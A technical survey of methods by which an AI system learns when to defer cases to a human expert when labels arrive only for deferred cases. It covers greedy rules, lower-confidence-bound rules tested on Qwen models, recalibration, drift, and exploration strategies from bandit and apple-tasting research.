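A greedy rule always takes the action with the best current estimate and never tries an action just to learn from it. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo worked out when such a rule recovers from a bad start, and their answer closely fits deferral once the two actions are on a common scale.

Saketos and colleagues, whose model the running example simplifies, show how to do this when reviews are immediate. The model's answer to a case is right or wrong whichever action the system takes, so subtracting the cost of a possible error from the cost of each action doesn't change which is better. Letting the model decide then has a reward of 0, and deferring has a reward equal to the error cost it avoids, minus the fee. In the running example, the reward for deferring averages 10 × 0.15 − 1 = 0.5 per case at the middle level and 10 × 0.02 − 1 = −0.8 at the high level. The system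 observes this reward only when it defers.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, define a decoy as a false account of the rewards that makes an inferior action look best but is correct about what that action pays. A greedy rule that settles on a decoy keeps taking the inferior action, and the results keep matching the decoy's predictions. If deferral is the better choice, every account that makes the model's own answer look best is a decoy, because it correctly gives that answer a payoff of 0. If the model's answer is better, there is no decoy, because any account that makes deferral look best must be wrong about what deferral pays, and deferring reveals the error.

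Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy rule's losses grow only with the logarithm of time when there is no decoy. When there is one, some initial data lead the rule to take the inferior action forever with positive probability, and its expected losses grow in proportion to time. They caution that this probability may be very small, but it isn't in the running example, because the rule starts from few reviews and the true accuracy is only 5 points below the threshold.

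Labels from other kinds of case can sometimes help a greedy rule correct its mistakes. If the team knew that accuracy rose in a straight line with the confidence score, reviews at two different low scores would be enough to estimate accuracy at the high ones. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy rules can succeed in linear problems like this if the cases are varied enough. When the only assumption is that similar cases have similar rewards, greedy rules fail on almost all problems. Deferral by confidence is usually closer to this second situation, since knowing that accuracy is 60% at the low level does little to help the team judge whether it is above or below 90% at the middle level.

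### Starting from the worst plausible accuracy

KL-PBD, the rule that Saketos and colleagues propose, replaces the average with a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest accuracy still compatible with the reviews. For a level with $N$ completed reviews and an average accuracy of $\hat h$, the bound $\underline h$ is the smallest $q\le\hat h$ for which

$$N\left[\hat h\log\frac{\hat h}{q}+(1-\hat h)\log\frac{1-\hat h}{1-q}\right]\le \log T+\log\log T$$

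where $T$ is the total number of decisions. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the rule its "KL". It measures how badly a true accuracy of $q$ would explain an observed average of $\hat h$. A level without reviews has a bound of zero, so the system begins by deferring everything it has room for.

With $T$ = 10,000, the right-hand side is about 11.4. If the model is right on 9 of the first 10 middle-level cases, the bound is 20%, and if it is right on 90 of the first 100, the bound is 70%. Both are far below the 90% threshold, so early good luck doesn't stop this rule as it stopped the greedy rule. The bound would almost never rise above 90% at a level where the true accuracy is 85%.

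The drawback is that many reviews at the high level are unnecessary. Even if the model's average there is exactly 98%, the bound needs about 223 reviews to pass 90%. Each review loses 0.8, for a total of about 180. By comparison, the greedy rule that checks after every review from the tenth onwards loses roughly 1,000 on average at the middle level, because it has a 67% chance of losing nearly 1,500. With ten times as many cases, KL-PBD would need about 272 reviews at the high level, while the greedy rule's loss would be ten times as large.

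The paper's guarantees have the same form. They concern regret, which is the extra expected cost compared with the best rule that knows each level's accuracy from the start. If there are $K$ confidence levels and the accuracies differ from the deferral threshold by at least $\gamma$ wherever the choice matters, KL-PBD's regret is at most of order

$$\frac{K\log T}{\gamma}$$

If some accuracies are arbitrarily close to the threshold, it takes many reviews to tell which side of it they are on, but each wrong choice adds little regret. Total regret is then at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also proves lower bounds showing that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can improve much on either rate.

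The guarantees hold even though the expert's queue delays the labels, so the system makes further decisions before it learns from earlier ones.

### Tests with Qwen models

Saketos and colleagues tested the rule with three small language models from the Qwen family. The questions came from GSM8K (8,792 school mathematics problems), NuminaMath (9,184 competition problems) and MedMCQA (187,005 multiple-choice questions from medical examinations). Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed placed the question in one of 21 confidence levels. The researchers then simulated a stream of 100,000 queries by drawing questions at random. The penalty was 1 for an error and 0.25 for a review, with a small penalty for keeping queries waiting. In each round, the expert had a 35% chance of finishing a waiting review.

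The greedy rule is KL-PBD with the average in place of the lower bound. Another rule does no learning and treats the agreement score as accuracy, so 80% agreement counts as 80% accuracy. KL-PBD+ is a variant with a smaller safety margin. The table gives the average regret over 100 runs.

| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Score at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
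| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 314 | 116 | 1,931 | 1,109 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, NuminaMath | 299 | 115 | 1,141 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MedMCQA | 101 | 47 | 2,520 | 1,366 |

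The greedy rule, which learns from selective feedback without exploring, had between about 2.5 and 25 times the regret of KL-PBD. In eight of the nine rows it also did worse than the rule that learned nothing. KL-PBD did worse than the face-value rule in three rows, where the agreement score was accurate enough that the extra reviews had so far added more regret than they prevented. On MedMCQA the score was nearly useless below full agreement, and even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time.

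When the stream grew from 10,000 to 100,000 queries, the greedy rule's regret grew about tenfold, as it would if the mistakes were permanent. The regret of KL-PBD and its variant grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4. The queue does not explain the difference, because the greedy rule also did worse in a separate test where the expert answered every deferred query immediately. In that test, on MedMCQA with Qwen3-4B and 50,000 queries, the greedy rule had a regret of 2,584, compared with 113 for KL-PBD.

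In an appendix to the paper, the researchers correlated each greedy run's regret with the share of queries it deferred, separately for each combination of model and question set. The correlations lay between −0.95 and −0.85, so runs that deferred less had much higher regret. On NuminaMath with Qwen2.5-0.5B, runs of the greedy rule that differed only by chance deferred between 15% and 31% of queries, and their regret ranged from 11 to 10,658.

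The luckiest runs of the greedy rule did far better than KL-PBD's average of 299, so a short trial could easily make the greedy rule look like the better choice. The deferral rate would also mislead a manager. When reviews fell from 31% of queries to 15% in these experiments, it usually meant that the system had wrongly stopped checking some levels, but a manager would think it had learned to handle more by itself.

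These results assume that the expert is always right, which may not hold in a real system. If the expert instead repeated the model's mistake on 5 of every 100 middle-level cases, the log would show an accuracy of 90% instead of 85%, and no number of further reviews would correct it. The results also assume that the accuracy at each level never changes, which the simulation guarantees by drawing every query from the same fixed set of questions. Finally, they assume that a few levels are enough. The benchmark rule uses the same levels, so regret doesn't include the harm done when one level mixes easy questions with a kind that the model nearly always gets wrong. Finer levels would help, but each new level needs its own reviews.

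### Recalibrating on deferred cases alone

Many teams would try to correct the model's confidence scores instead of learning each level separately. Scores are calibrated if the model is right on 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence, and likewise for every other value. Recalibration fits a curve from reported scores to observed accuracy. If the only labels come from deferred cases, the team fits the curve on low scores but applies it to high ones.

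Suppose the model in the running example reports a confidence of 50% at the low level, 82% at the middle level and 97% at the high level. The expert's reviews show that the model is right in 60% of low-level cases, so the team concludes that the model is underconfident and adds 10 points to every score. The middle level moves from 82% to 92%, and the model keeps deciding those cases alone. Without the correction, the team would have correctly deferred them based on the score of 82%.

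The Qwen experiments contain a real example of this pattern. On GSM8K and NuminaMath, Saketos and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B was underconfident at low scores and overconfident at high ones, so a correction learned only from the low scores would have adjusted the high scores in the wrong direction.

A correction in the other direction would do less lasting damage. If the model reported 75% at the low level, where it is right 60% of the time, the team would subtract 15 points everywhere and defer every case. The expert would have more work for a while, but the expert's labels would soon show that the correction was wrong for the high level.

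The errors among unreviewed cases can also be fewer than the scores suggest. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system in which a language model sorts patients' treatments into successive lines of therapy and people review some of the results. The estimated error rate among unreviewed patients depends on how well the confidence scores are calibrated for those patients in particular. In the study's evaluation, the calibrated scores were too cautious, and the model was right about low-confidence patients more often than predicted. The true error rate in the partly reviewed group fell to 5% after people had reviewed 42% of the patients, but the estimate fell to 5% only at 56%, so the mistake led to extra reviews rather than missed errors. The researchers could see this because they had the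 correct answers for the unreviewed patients, which a team using the system would not have.

### Retraining a fixed threshold on its own selections

More data of the same kind may not help. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows this in simulated lending based on real credit-score statistics. A new bank wants to lend to anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying but doesn't know how scores relate to repayment. It first lends only above a cut-off score, then fits a standard statistical model (a logistic regression) to the repayments it sees and lends according to that model.

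The researchers simulated 10,000 applicants for each of a range of cut-offs between 500 and 800. With cut-offs of 650 or more, the lending decisions were essentially useless, and collecting more data in the same way did not fix them. More lenient cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions. A bank with a high cut-off is like a team that defers only the cases with its very lowest confidence scores and recalibrates on those.

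Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining can fail. If the bank starts out stricter than the best rule, and retraining never causes it to accept a kind of applicant it previously rejected, it never reaches the best rule. A learning method that changes only in response to errors on its training data stops changing once it makes no such errors, so from then on it accepts no new kinds of applicant. Other methods may start accepting new kinds because of how they happen to extrapolate, so the result doesn't apply to every retrained threshold.

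Deferring a case corresponds to granting a loan, since both actions produce the label. The harmful starting point is then a rule that defers too little, like the current rule in the running example. An important difference is that rejecting an applicant costs the bank nothing, whatever they would have done with the loan, while a wrong autonomous answer incurs a loss of 10. The lending paper assumes that the action without a label has a constant payoff, because nobody could calculate a payoff that varied with the unseen label.

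The subtraction described earlier removes this difference. Let $y$ be 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the rule defers a case with features $x$. After subtracting the error cost from both actions and dividing by 10, the value of a deferral rule is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(x)\,\big(P(y=1\mid x)-0.1\big)\big]$$

This is the bank's profit formula with a break-even point of 10% instead of 70%. The results about fixed thresholds therefore also apply to deferral, at least for comparing one rule with another. The formula can't be used to calculate the total loss from missed errors, because the subtraction removes it.

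The match weakens if the expert makes mistakes, because the value of deferring then also depends on how often the expert is wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues also assume a population that stays the same over time and ignorability, which fails if staff pull out odd-looking cases.

Its proposed remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. The chance can be small, and it doesn't have to be random, since accepting every $n$th applicant would also work. If the bank knows each applicant's chance of acceptance, it can use inverse probability weighting to learn the best rule from its own data. In an experiment with records of criminal defendants from Florida, a fixed threshold did slightly better at first. The rules that explored soon overtook it, and by halfway through the 200 rounds they had done better in total, even counting their losses from exploration. The researchers note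 that these records probably suffer from selective labels themselves, so the experiment compares the rules on this dataset but doesn't show how they would perform in a real court.

Exploring is easier to justify in deferral than in lending or bail. When a bank explores, it lends to people it expects to default, and a default hurts the borrower too. A deferral system explores by sending an expert cases that the model would probably have got right. This takes the expert's time, but a good expert doesn't harm the person whose case it is.

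Exploration still has drawbacks, and how much is worthwhile depends on how long the system will run. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a lender whose applicants all look alike. If future profits count for less than present ones, the best policy may be to stop lending for good after enough defaults, even though the defaults could have been bad luck. The lender should be more lenient early on, when a new label can still influence many later decisions. Wei also shows that if only the long-run average matters, the lender should always keep some chance of lending, whatever it has seen. By the same reasoning, a team with 50 middle-level cases left before it replaces the model has little reason to use 50 reviews to measure the model's accuracy.

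### Drift where nobody is looking

Even a rule that starts cautiously and learns the right threshold can become wrong if the model's accuracy changes after reviews stop. Suppose KL-PBD has correctly let the model decide cases at the high level after 223 reviews, and the model's accuracy there then falls from 98% to 80%. The average loss per answer rises from 0.2 to 2, and deferral would reduce it by 1. But the lower bound is still calculated from the old reviews, so the rule keeps letting the model decide.

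Monitoring the incoming cases may not reveal the change either. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes changes in the cases from changes in which answer is correct for a given case. Without labels, a monitor can detect drift only if the cases change. For example, if a shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, customers may ask the same questions and the model may give the same answers with the same high confidence, but many of those answers will now be wrong.

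At a level that the system still defers, new labels do reflect a change, but the rule may react slowly. Suppose the low level has 1,000 reviews with an accuracy of 60%, and an update raises the model's accuracy there to 95%. The overall average reaches 90% only after another 6,000 reviews, each of which wastes 0.5. The mistake then ends, after wasting 3,000 in total.

Giving old labels less weight speeds up the correction. One method in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) multiplies the weight of past labels by 0.95 with each new batch of cases. If the rule also used a lower confidence bound, this discounting would also help at levels where the system no longer defers cases. The bound would fall as the old reviews lost weight, and the rule would eventually start deferring some of these cases again.

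A team might instead look for drift by reviewing the autonomous cases that seem most suspicious. In the same paper's simulations, audits that favour unusual examples give biased estimates even before any drift. The paper corrects these estimates using each example's known probability of being picked, which requires the team to choose cases by a recorded procedure. Random audits, in which people review autonomous cases drawn with known probabilities, meet this condition.

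Even well-chosen reviews describe only the period they come from. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this for fraud teams that let a model approve or block payments automatically. Whatever the history of past cases, scores and labels, the model could be right about all the current payments whose labels have not yet arrived, or wrong about all of them. The history would be the same either way, so the team cannot use it to put a limit on the current error rate without assuming something about how fast errors can change.

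Deng builds that assumption into the decision. For each group of payments, the team uses random audits to calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate, then adds an allowance for drift. The allowance is a fixed rate multiplied by the average age of the audits. The model may decide these payments alone only if the sum stays within the limit. Suppose the bound is 4%, the limit is 10%, and the team allows for half a percentage point of drift per month. Once the audits are on average more than 12 months old, the payments go back to the analysts until there is newer evidence.

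The team has to choose a drift rate before it looks at the audit errors, because the rate can't be inferred from changes in the model's scores. If the real drift is faster, the guarantee weakens by the difference in rates multiplied by the age of the audits. For example, if the team chose half a point per month but the real drift was one point, a 10% limit based on 6-month-old audits would in effect be 13%.

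## How many extra deferrals does learning require?

Under deferral-only feedback, a system learns only from the cases that humans review. KL-PBD, for example, needed over 200 reviews of high-confidence cases that the model would nearly always have got right. How far a better method could reduce that number depends on what it can assume about the cases. Gangrade and colleagues assume very little, so their results are a useful baseline for methods that assume more.

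### The game and its two quantities

A system faces $T$ cases in turn. It starts with a finite list of $N$ candidate rules. For each possible case, a rule either gives an answer or defers, and one of the rules always defers. The cases need not follow any fixed pattern, and whoever produces them may react to everything the system has done so far, as fraudsters might.

Gangrade and colleagues count mistakes and excess deferrals separately, because a system can reduce one by increasing the other. A mistake is a wrong answer that the system gave without review. Excess deferrals are counted relative to the best error-free rule, which is the candidate that would have deferred least often among those that would have made no mistakes on the whole stream. At least one candidate is always error-free, because the list includes a rule that defers everything. A system that never defers has no excess deferrals,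 but it may make many mistakes.

Their algorithm, the versioned uniform explorer (VUE), keeps every candidate that it has not yet seen make a mistake. When a case arrives, it looks at what the surviving candidates would do:

- If they all agree, it does the same.
- If they disagree, it defers with probability $p$. The label then arrives, and the algorithm removes every candidate that would have given a wrong answer.
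- Otherwise it gives an answer that at least one survivor proposes.

### Why a faulty candidate does not last

Suppose a surviving candidate would give a wrong answer to some case. The best error-free rule is also a survivor, and on that case it either gives the right answer or defers. The two therefore disagree, so the algorithm defers with probability $p$, and if it does, it removes the faulty candidate. The chance that a candidate survives $k$ errors is $(1-p)^k$, and the average number of errors it makes before a review catches it is

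$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

or slightly less than $1/p$. With $p$ = 5%, that is 19 errors. Nobody can arrange the cases to avoid this, since the random choice doesn't depend on the case or on anything that came before.

Every mistake by the system copies an error by some survivor, and at most $N-1$ candidates are faulty, so the system makes fewer than $(N-1)/p$ mistakes on average. When all survivors defer, the best error-free rule defers too, so the only excess deferrals are the random ones, and there are at most $pT$ of those on average.

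A larger $p$ therefore reduces mistakes and increases deferrals. If the system sets $p=T^{-\mu}$, with $\mu$ between 0 and 1, it makes on the order of $T^{\mu}$ mistakes and $T^{1-\mu}$ excess deferrals, ignoring logarithms and the number of candidates. For 10,000 cases, $\mu=1/2$ gives 100 of each, while $\mu=1/4$ gives 10 mistakes and 1,000 excess deferrals.

No algorithm can improve on this trade-off as $T$ grows, even if the cases come from a fixed distribution. To see why, suppose that all cases look alike and there are two candidates, one that always answers and one that always defers. If the answers are always right, every deferral is an excess deferral. But if 0.5% of the answers are wrong, the error-free choice is to defer every case. At that error rate, a review of 100 cases will find no errors about 61% of the time, and the review then gives no evidence for deferring.

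Gangrade and colleagues prove a lower bound that relates excess deferrals to mistakes. If a system makes 100 excess deferrals on average in 10,000 cases when the answers are always right, it must make at least about 18 mistakes on average when the answers are wrong 0.5% of the time. If it makes only 10 excess deferrals on average, it must make at least about 183 mistakes on average when the answers are wrong 5% of the time.

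### What the guarantee leaves open

These are rates of growth, and the guarantee for a particular number of cases can be much weaker. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the paper's bound on VUE's mistakes is

$$M_T\le\frac{9N\log(2N/\delta)}{p}$$

To balance the two quantities, the paper suggests $p=\sqrt{N/T}$, which is about 3.2% for 10 candidates and 10,000 cases. At 95% confidence, the bound on excess deferrals is then about 371, which is informative, but the bound on mistakes is about 17,050, which is more than the number of cases. The bound on mistakes falls below 10,000 only when $p$ is above 5.4%, and it is still about 1,080 when the system reviews almost half of all disputed cases. With 10 candidates and the suggested $p$, the bound guarantees an error rate below 1% only if the stream has at least about 290 million cases.

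Most of this comes from the constants in the proof. Applying the survival probability $(1-p)^k$ directly to nine faulty candidates gives at most about 276 mistakes on average, and at most about 1,450 with 95% probability. A team could also choose $p$ to suit its costs. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, as in the running example, a $p$ of about 9.5% is better than 3.2%, and gives at most 86 mistakes and 949 excess deferrals on average.

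The number of mistakes can also grow with the number of candidates, $N$. Suppose cases arrive one kind at a time, and for each kind only one surviving candidate would answer, and wrongly. VUE chooses answers over deferrals, so it makes about $1/p$ mistakes on each kind before it removes the candidate responsible. Gangrade and colleagues don't know whether another algorithm could avoid this without reviewing more. If the cases come from a fixed distribution, a variant of VUE replaces the factor $N$ with logarithms. The variant gives more weight to candidates that defer less and chooses among them without looking at the current case.

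A more basic limitation is that VUE is compared with an error-free rule. In the running example, the model makes errors at all three confidence levels, so the only error-free rule is to defer everything. VUE would eventually reach that rule, which costs 10,000, while the best available rule costs 5,200. Even at the high level, where the model is right 98% of the time, a $p$ of 3.2% would catch an error about once in 1,600 cases, and VUE would then remove every candidate that had answered that case wrongly.

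The researchers had the same difficulty, because none of their 600 candidates was free of errors. They therefore removed a candidate only when its errors on the reviewed cases exceeded an allowance. With a tolerance of 2%, for example, the allowance was 4 errors in 100 reviews. They tested this on small images (CIFAR-10), using the true labels in place of an expert. They also tested it on gas sensor readings, where a classifier that used 8 sensors deferred to a model that used 16.

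The researchers also identified, in hindsight, the candidate that would have deferred least while making no more mistakes than the system. The system deferred more often than that candidate, and the number of extra deferrals seemed to grow with the square root of the number of cases. This suggests that the method can work without an error-free rule, but the guarantees don't cover the version with an allowance. Someone also has to choose the tolerance, and the researchers leave open how a system could do this while it runs.

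### Asking where a label would teach most

VUE chooses its reviews at random among disputed cases. Gangrade and colleagues call this somewhat unsatisfying and expect that a system could do better by adapting its reviews to the case. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) develop such a method in *Online Decision Mediation*. In their main example, a junior doctor diagnoses each patient, and a system accepts the diagnosis, proposes its own or asks a senior doctor. Asking incurs a fee, but it is the only action that reveals the correct diagnosis, which the system adds to its training data. Without the junior doctor, the system would choose only between its own diagnosis and asking the senior doctor, as in ordinary deferral.

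A greedy system asks only when the fee is lower than its estimated chance of error, so it stops asking as soon as the model is wrongly confident. Standard bandit algorithms explore more, but Jarrett and colleagues point out that most of their exploration would be wasted here. With three possible diagnoses, the system has five actions: accept, ask, or propose one of the three. Trying an action normally reveals its reward, but here the system learns only by asking. Bandit algorithms that are deliberately optimistic about uncertain actions would do even worse, because they would overrate the unchecked diagnoses and ask less often.

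The proposed method, UMPIRE, keeps the greedy rule but discounts the fee when a label would be informative. It draws a set of plausible models, all consistent with the labels so far, and compares their predictions for the current case. If the $i$th of $s$ models gives the probabilities $p_i$, the information that a label would provide is approximately

$$I = H\Big[\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_i\Big]-\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}H[p_i]$$

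where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the models' average prediction is 50% for each. If every model predicts 50%, the patient's symptoms are themselves ambiguous, $I$ is zero, and UMPIRE applies the full fee. If half of the models assign 100% to one diagnosis and half assign 100% to the other, a label would show which half is right, and the fee drops to zero. If the two halves assign 90% instead, the fee drops by about 70%. As labels accumulate, the plausible models become more alike and the fee returns to its full amount.

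Jarrett and colleagues tested UMPIRE on six tasks. The expert was either the recorded answers or a trained program. They also simulated a human, whose answers they altered at random with a probability of one half. UMPIRE had lower cumulative regret than the other methods throughout. The most informative comparison is with a system that asked equally often, with the same decline over time, but chose its cases at random. The table shows how many cases each system left unreviewed even though both the human and the model were wrong.

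| Task | Cases | Random requests | UMPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying synthetic points | 500 | 20 | 6 |
| Identifying high-energy particles | 2,000 | 154 | 112 |
| Recognising hand postures | 2,000 | 93 | 42 |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | 2,000 | 291 | 212 |
| Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | 2,000 | 175 | 125 |
| Grading lung disease in cystic fibrosis | 2,000 | 155 | 119 |

Choosing cases for review by how informative they would be reduced these errors by 23% to 70% with the same number of reviews. The advantage was smaller when the expert's answers were noisy. It was also smaller when asking the expert took few resources, because a system can then ask about most of the doubtful cases.

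Unlike random reviews, the method misses mistakes that all the plausible models share, because it selects cases where those models disagree. Jarrett and colleagues suggest adding a small probability of requesting a label at random, which would eventually bring in labels for these cases. Their theorem concerns only how much one more label could improve the model. It doesn't limit the total loss, whereas the bounds for VUE and KL-PBD do.

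### When labels on hard cases describe the easy ones

Two papers from October 2025 obtain stronger guarantees by assuming more about how cases and labels are related. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, study patients who arrive one at a time. For each patient, a hospital can pay for a test that reveals whether the patient has a disease, or it can predict the result from the patient's features. It aims to use as few tests as possible while keeping the overall error rate below a limit $\alpha$. With high probability, the limit must hold after every patient, not just at the end.

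The method, called SCOUT, assumes that a patient's risk follows a logistic curve,

$$P(\text{disease}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^{\top}x}}$$

where $x$ is the patient's list of features and $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights. Patients near the middle of the curve are the hardest to predict, so SCOUT tests those whose estimated score $\theta^{\top}x$ is close to zero. It makes this zone wider than its estimates suggest, to allow for errors in the weights and in the distribution of patients, and narrows it as data accumulate. With high probability, it tests every patient whom the comparison rule, a fixed threshold with full knowledge of the risks, would test. The number of additional tests grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$.

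SCOUT needs no random reviews. The proof assumes that even the fully informed rule would test some patients, and their results are enough to estimate the weights, which determine the risk of everyone else. In the running example, this would be like using reviews at the low level to learn the error rate at the high level. This works if the curve is logistic. If it isn't, the model may be badly wrong about the patients SCOUT never tests, and the tests near the middle may not reveal the error.

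The paper also assumes that patients come independently from a fixed distribution that covers the whole range of possible features without gaps. It further assumes that the weights and the features each have a length of at most 1, so the score lies between −1 and 1 and the risk between 27% and 73%. Even the clearest prediction is therefore wrong at least 27% of the time. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, a hospital could leave at most 19% of patients untested, so even the fully informed rule would have to test at least 81%. Baharav and colleagues say that better confidence bounds would allow a wider range of scores.

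In their simulations, with limits of 5% and 10%, SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and approached it without going over. The informed rule, which meets the limit only on average, often exceeded it. The data were artificial, so the results don't show how SCOUT would do with real patients.

The other paper is Réveillard and colleagues' study of customer support. It uses a language model's embedding to represent each query as a point in space, with similar queries close together. Its main assumption is that the queries with a given answer fill a convex region, so any point between two of them has the same answer. For each answer, the Conservative Hull-based Classifier (CHC) keeps the smallest convex region containing the queries that the expert has labelled with that answer. It answers a new query itself if the query falls inside one of these regions, and otherwise calls the expert.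 If the assumption holds, CHC never makes a mistake.

In one dimension, the reason it needs few calls is simple. For each answer, the algorithm stores the lowest and highest query so far. After $n$ queries with the same answer, the next one with that answer is equally likely to take any of $n+1$ places in the order, so the chance that it is a new lowest or highest is $2/(n+1)$. Adding up these chances gives a logarithm, and with $N$ possible answers the expected number of expert calls is at most

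$$2N\log(T+1)$$

That is about 184 calls with 10 answers and 10,000 queries, and about 276 with a million queries. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in one dimension. In $d$ dimensions, the number of calls grows no faster than $(\log T)^d$.

The trade-off that Gangrade and colleagues proved does not apply here. In their lower bound, an answer could be right on one case and wrong on another that looked the same, so one review settled little. Here, the label at each reviewed point is certain, and it also settles the answer for every point between that point and others with the same label. If the assumption is false, the errors are permanent. Suppose that queries at both ends of a line need one answer and those in the middle need another. If the first few queries come from the two ends, CHC treats the whole middle as settled, so it always gives the wrong answer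 there and never calls the expert.

The queries must also come independently from a fixed distribution. An opponent who chose them could keep picking points between the known regions of two answers, forcing the system to call the expert nearly every time or risk a mistake. VUE works against such opponents partly because its list of candidates is finite, while a boundary on a line can lie in infinitely many places.

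Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and CHC would call the expert for nearly every query until the number of queries was exponential in the dimension. The paper offers two alternatives. The first estimates the centre of each group of queries, then always guesses the group whose centre is nearest. If the groups are equally common and far enough apart, its regret is proportional to $N\log N$ while $T\le e^d$. The second is the Generalized Hull-based Classifier (GHC), which guesses when a query is much closer to one region than to any other. A threshold $\tau$ sets how much closer it has to be.

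Réveillard and colleagues tested these methods on Quora questions in 1,103 groups, where the questions in each group share one answer. A correct guess added 1 point, an expert call deducted 1 and a wrong guess deducted 10. GHC had the lowest regret, averaged over three runs, and its lead over the next best method widened with time. The method based on centres barely learned, because many groups contained only a few questions. But GHC has no proven limit on its regret, and the researchers chose its threshold by trying several values and keeping the best. That comparison wouldn't be possible in a live system, which would have no record of which guesses were wrong.

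### What carries over from apple tasting

With an expert who is always right, deferring corresponds to predicting 1 in apple tasting, so some results about apple tasting carry over directly.

Suppose there are thousands of kinds of query, and a model always fails on one kind and never on the others, but nobody knows which one. One strategy is to let each kind pass 100 times without review, then review it the next time it appears. A single review shows whether the model fails on that kind. In 10,000 cases, at most 99 kinds can appear 101 times, so the team makes at most 99 needless reviews and misses at most 100 errors. Chase and Mehalel trace this type of strategy to Helmbold and colleagues. If there were only 10 kinds, the team could review each one the first time it appeared and would make at most 9 needless reviews, however long the system ran.

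These are examples of a general pattern. If some hypothesis on the learner's list is always right, the best possible number of mistakes is constant, grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, or grows in proportion to $T$, depending on the list. Raman and colleagues proved this for learners that may act at random. Chase and Mehalel extended the result to deterministic learners, which can learn the same problems but make up to $\sqrt{\log T}$ times as many mistakes on some of them.

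The costs of deferral don't change these rates. In the running example, a needless review wastes 1 and a missed error wastes 9, the cost of the error minus the cost of the review that would have prevented it. Multiplying a limit on apple-tasting mistakes by 9 therefore gives a limit on wasted cost.

This no longer works if the model is only sometimes wrong on cases that look alike. Apple-tasting results for this situation compare the learner with the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes, counting both kinds of mistake equally. In the running example, never deferring makes 970 mistakes, all of them missed errors. The best deferral rule, which sends the low and middle levels to the expert, makes 3,270: 3,150 deferrals where the model was right and 120 missed errors among the cases it keeps. Never deferring is therefore much better by this count, even though it costs 9,700 and the deferral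 rule costs 5,200. The rankings differ because apple tasting counts a prediction of 1 as a mistake whenever the label is 0, whereas a deferral can be worth its fee even if the expert usually finds that the model was right.

Apple tasting shows why it can help to choose reviews at random. Suppose the best hypothesis makes up to 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a randomised learner can keep its mistakes to about 200, but for many problems a deterministic one may make about 1,000. In rough outline, Chase and Mehalel divide the cases into 10 blocks of 1,000, with a different hypothesis in each block predicting that the model is wrong. If the review schedule covers at least 100 cases in every block and the model is right, the team makes at least 1,000 needless reviews. If it covers fewer than 100 cases in some block, an opponent who knows the schedule can make the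 model wrong on every unreviewed case in that block, so the team misses more than 900 errors and sees none. Random reviews prevent this because the opponent can't know which cases will be reviewed.

A team with a backlog has another advantage because it can choose the order of its cases. Suppose a model is wrong below some unknown confidence score and right above it. If an opponent chose the order, each new case could fall between the highest score known to be wrong and the lowest known to be right, and the team could keep making mistakes. A team that chooses the order can send cases to the expert from the lowest score upwards. Once the expert finds that the model was right, the team can accept all the remaining answers. It will have made one unnecessary review and accepted no wrong answers. Devale and colleagues show that choosing the order makes some otherwise unlearnable problems learnable,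 and that it adds another possible rate, at which mistakes grow no faster than $\log T$.

### Exploring less as labels accumulate

VUE uses the same probability $p$ for as long as its candidates disagree. In Wei's lending problem, by contrast, the best policy explores less over time, and its formula shows why. In deferral terms, consider a single confidence level, where deferral is worthwhile if the model's error rate is above $c$. After $n$ labels, the estimated error rate is $\hat q$. If future gains count for less by a factor $\beta$ with each case, the value of acting optimally from then on is

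$$V(n,\hat q)=\max\Big\{0,\ \hat q-c+\beta\Big[\hat q\,V\Big(n+1,\tfrac{n\hat q+1}{n+1}\Big)+(1-\hat q)\,V\Big(n+1,\tfrac{n\hat q}{n+1}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

The zero is the value of never reviewing again. The term $\hat q-c$ is the immediate gain from a review, which is negative when the model seems accurate enough. The rest is the value of what the system could do after the review, which depends on whether the review found an error. A review can therefore be worthwhile even at an immediate loss if its result might change later decisions.

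Suppose $c$ is 10%, and the expert has found 1 error in 11 reviews, so the estimate is 9.1%. With the running example's costs, another review has an expected loss of about 0.09. But if the expert finds an error in that review, the estimate rises to 16.7%, and the expected gain from each later deferral is 0.67. After 10 errors in 110 reviews, the estimate is again 9.1%, but one more error would raise it only to 9.9%, which is still below 10%, so the next label can't change the decision by itself.

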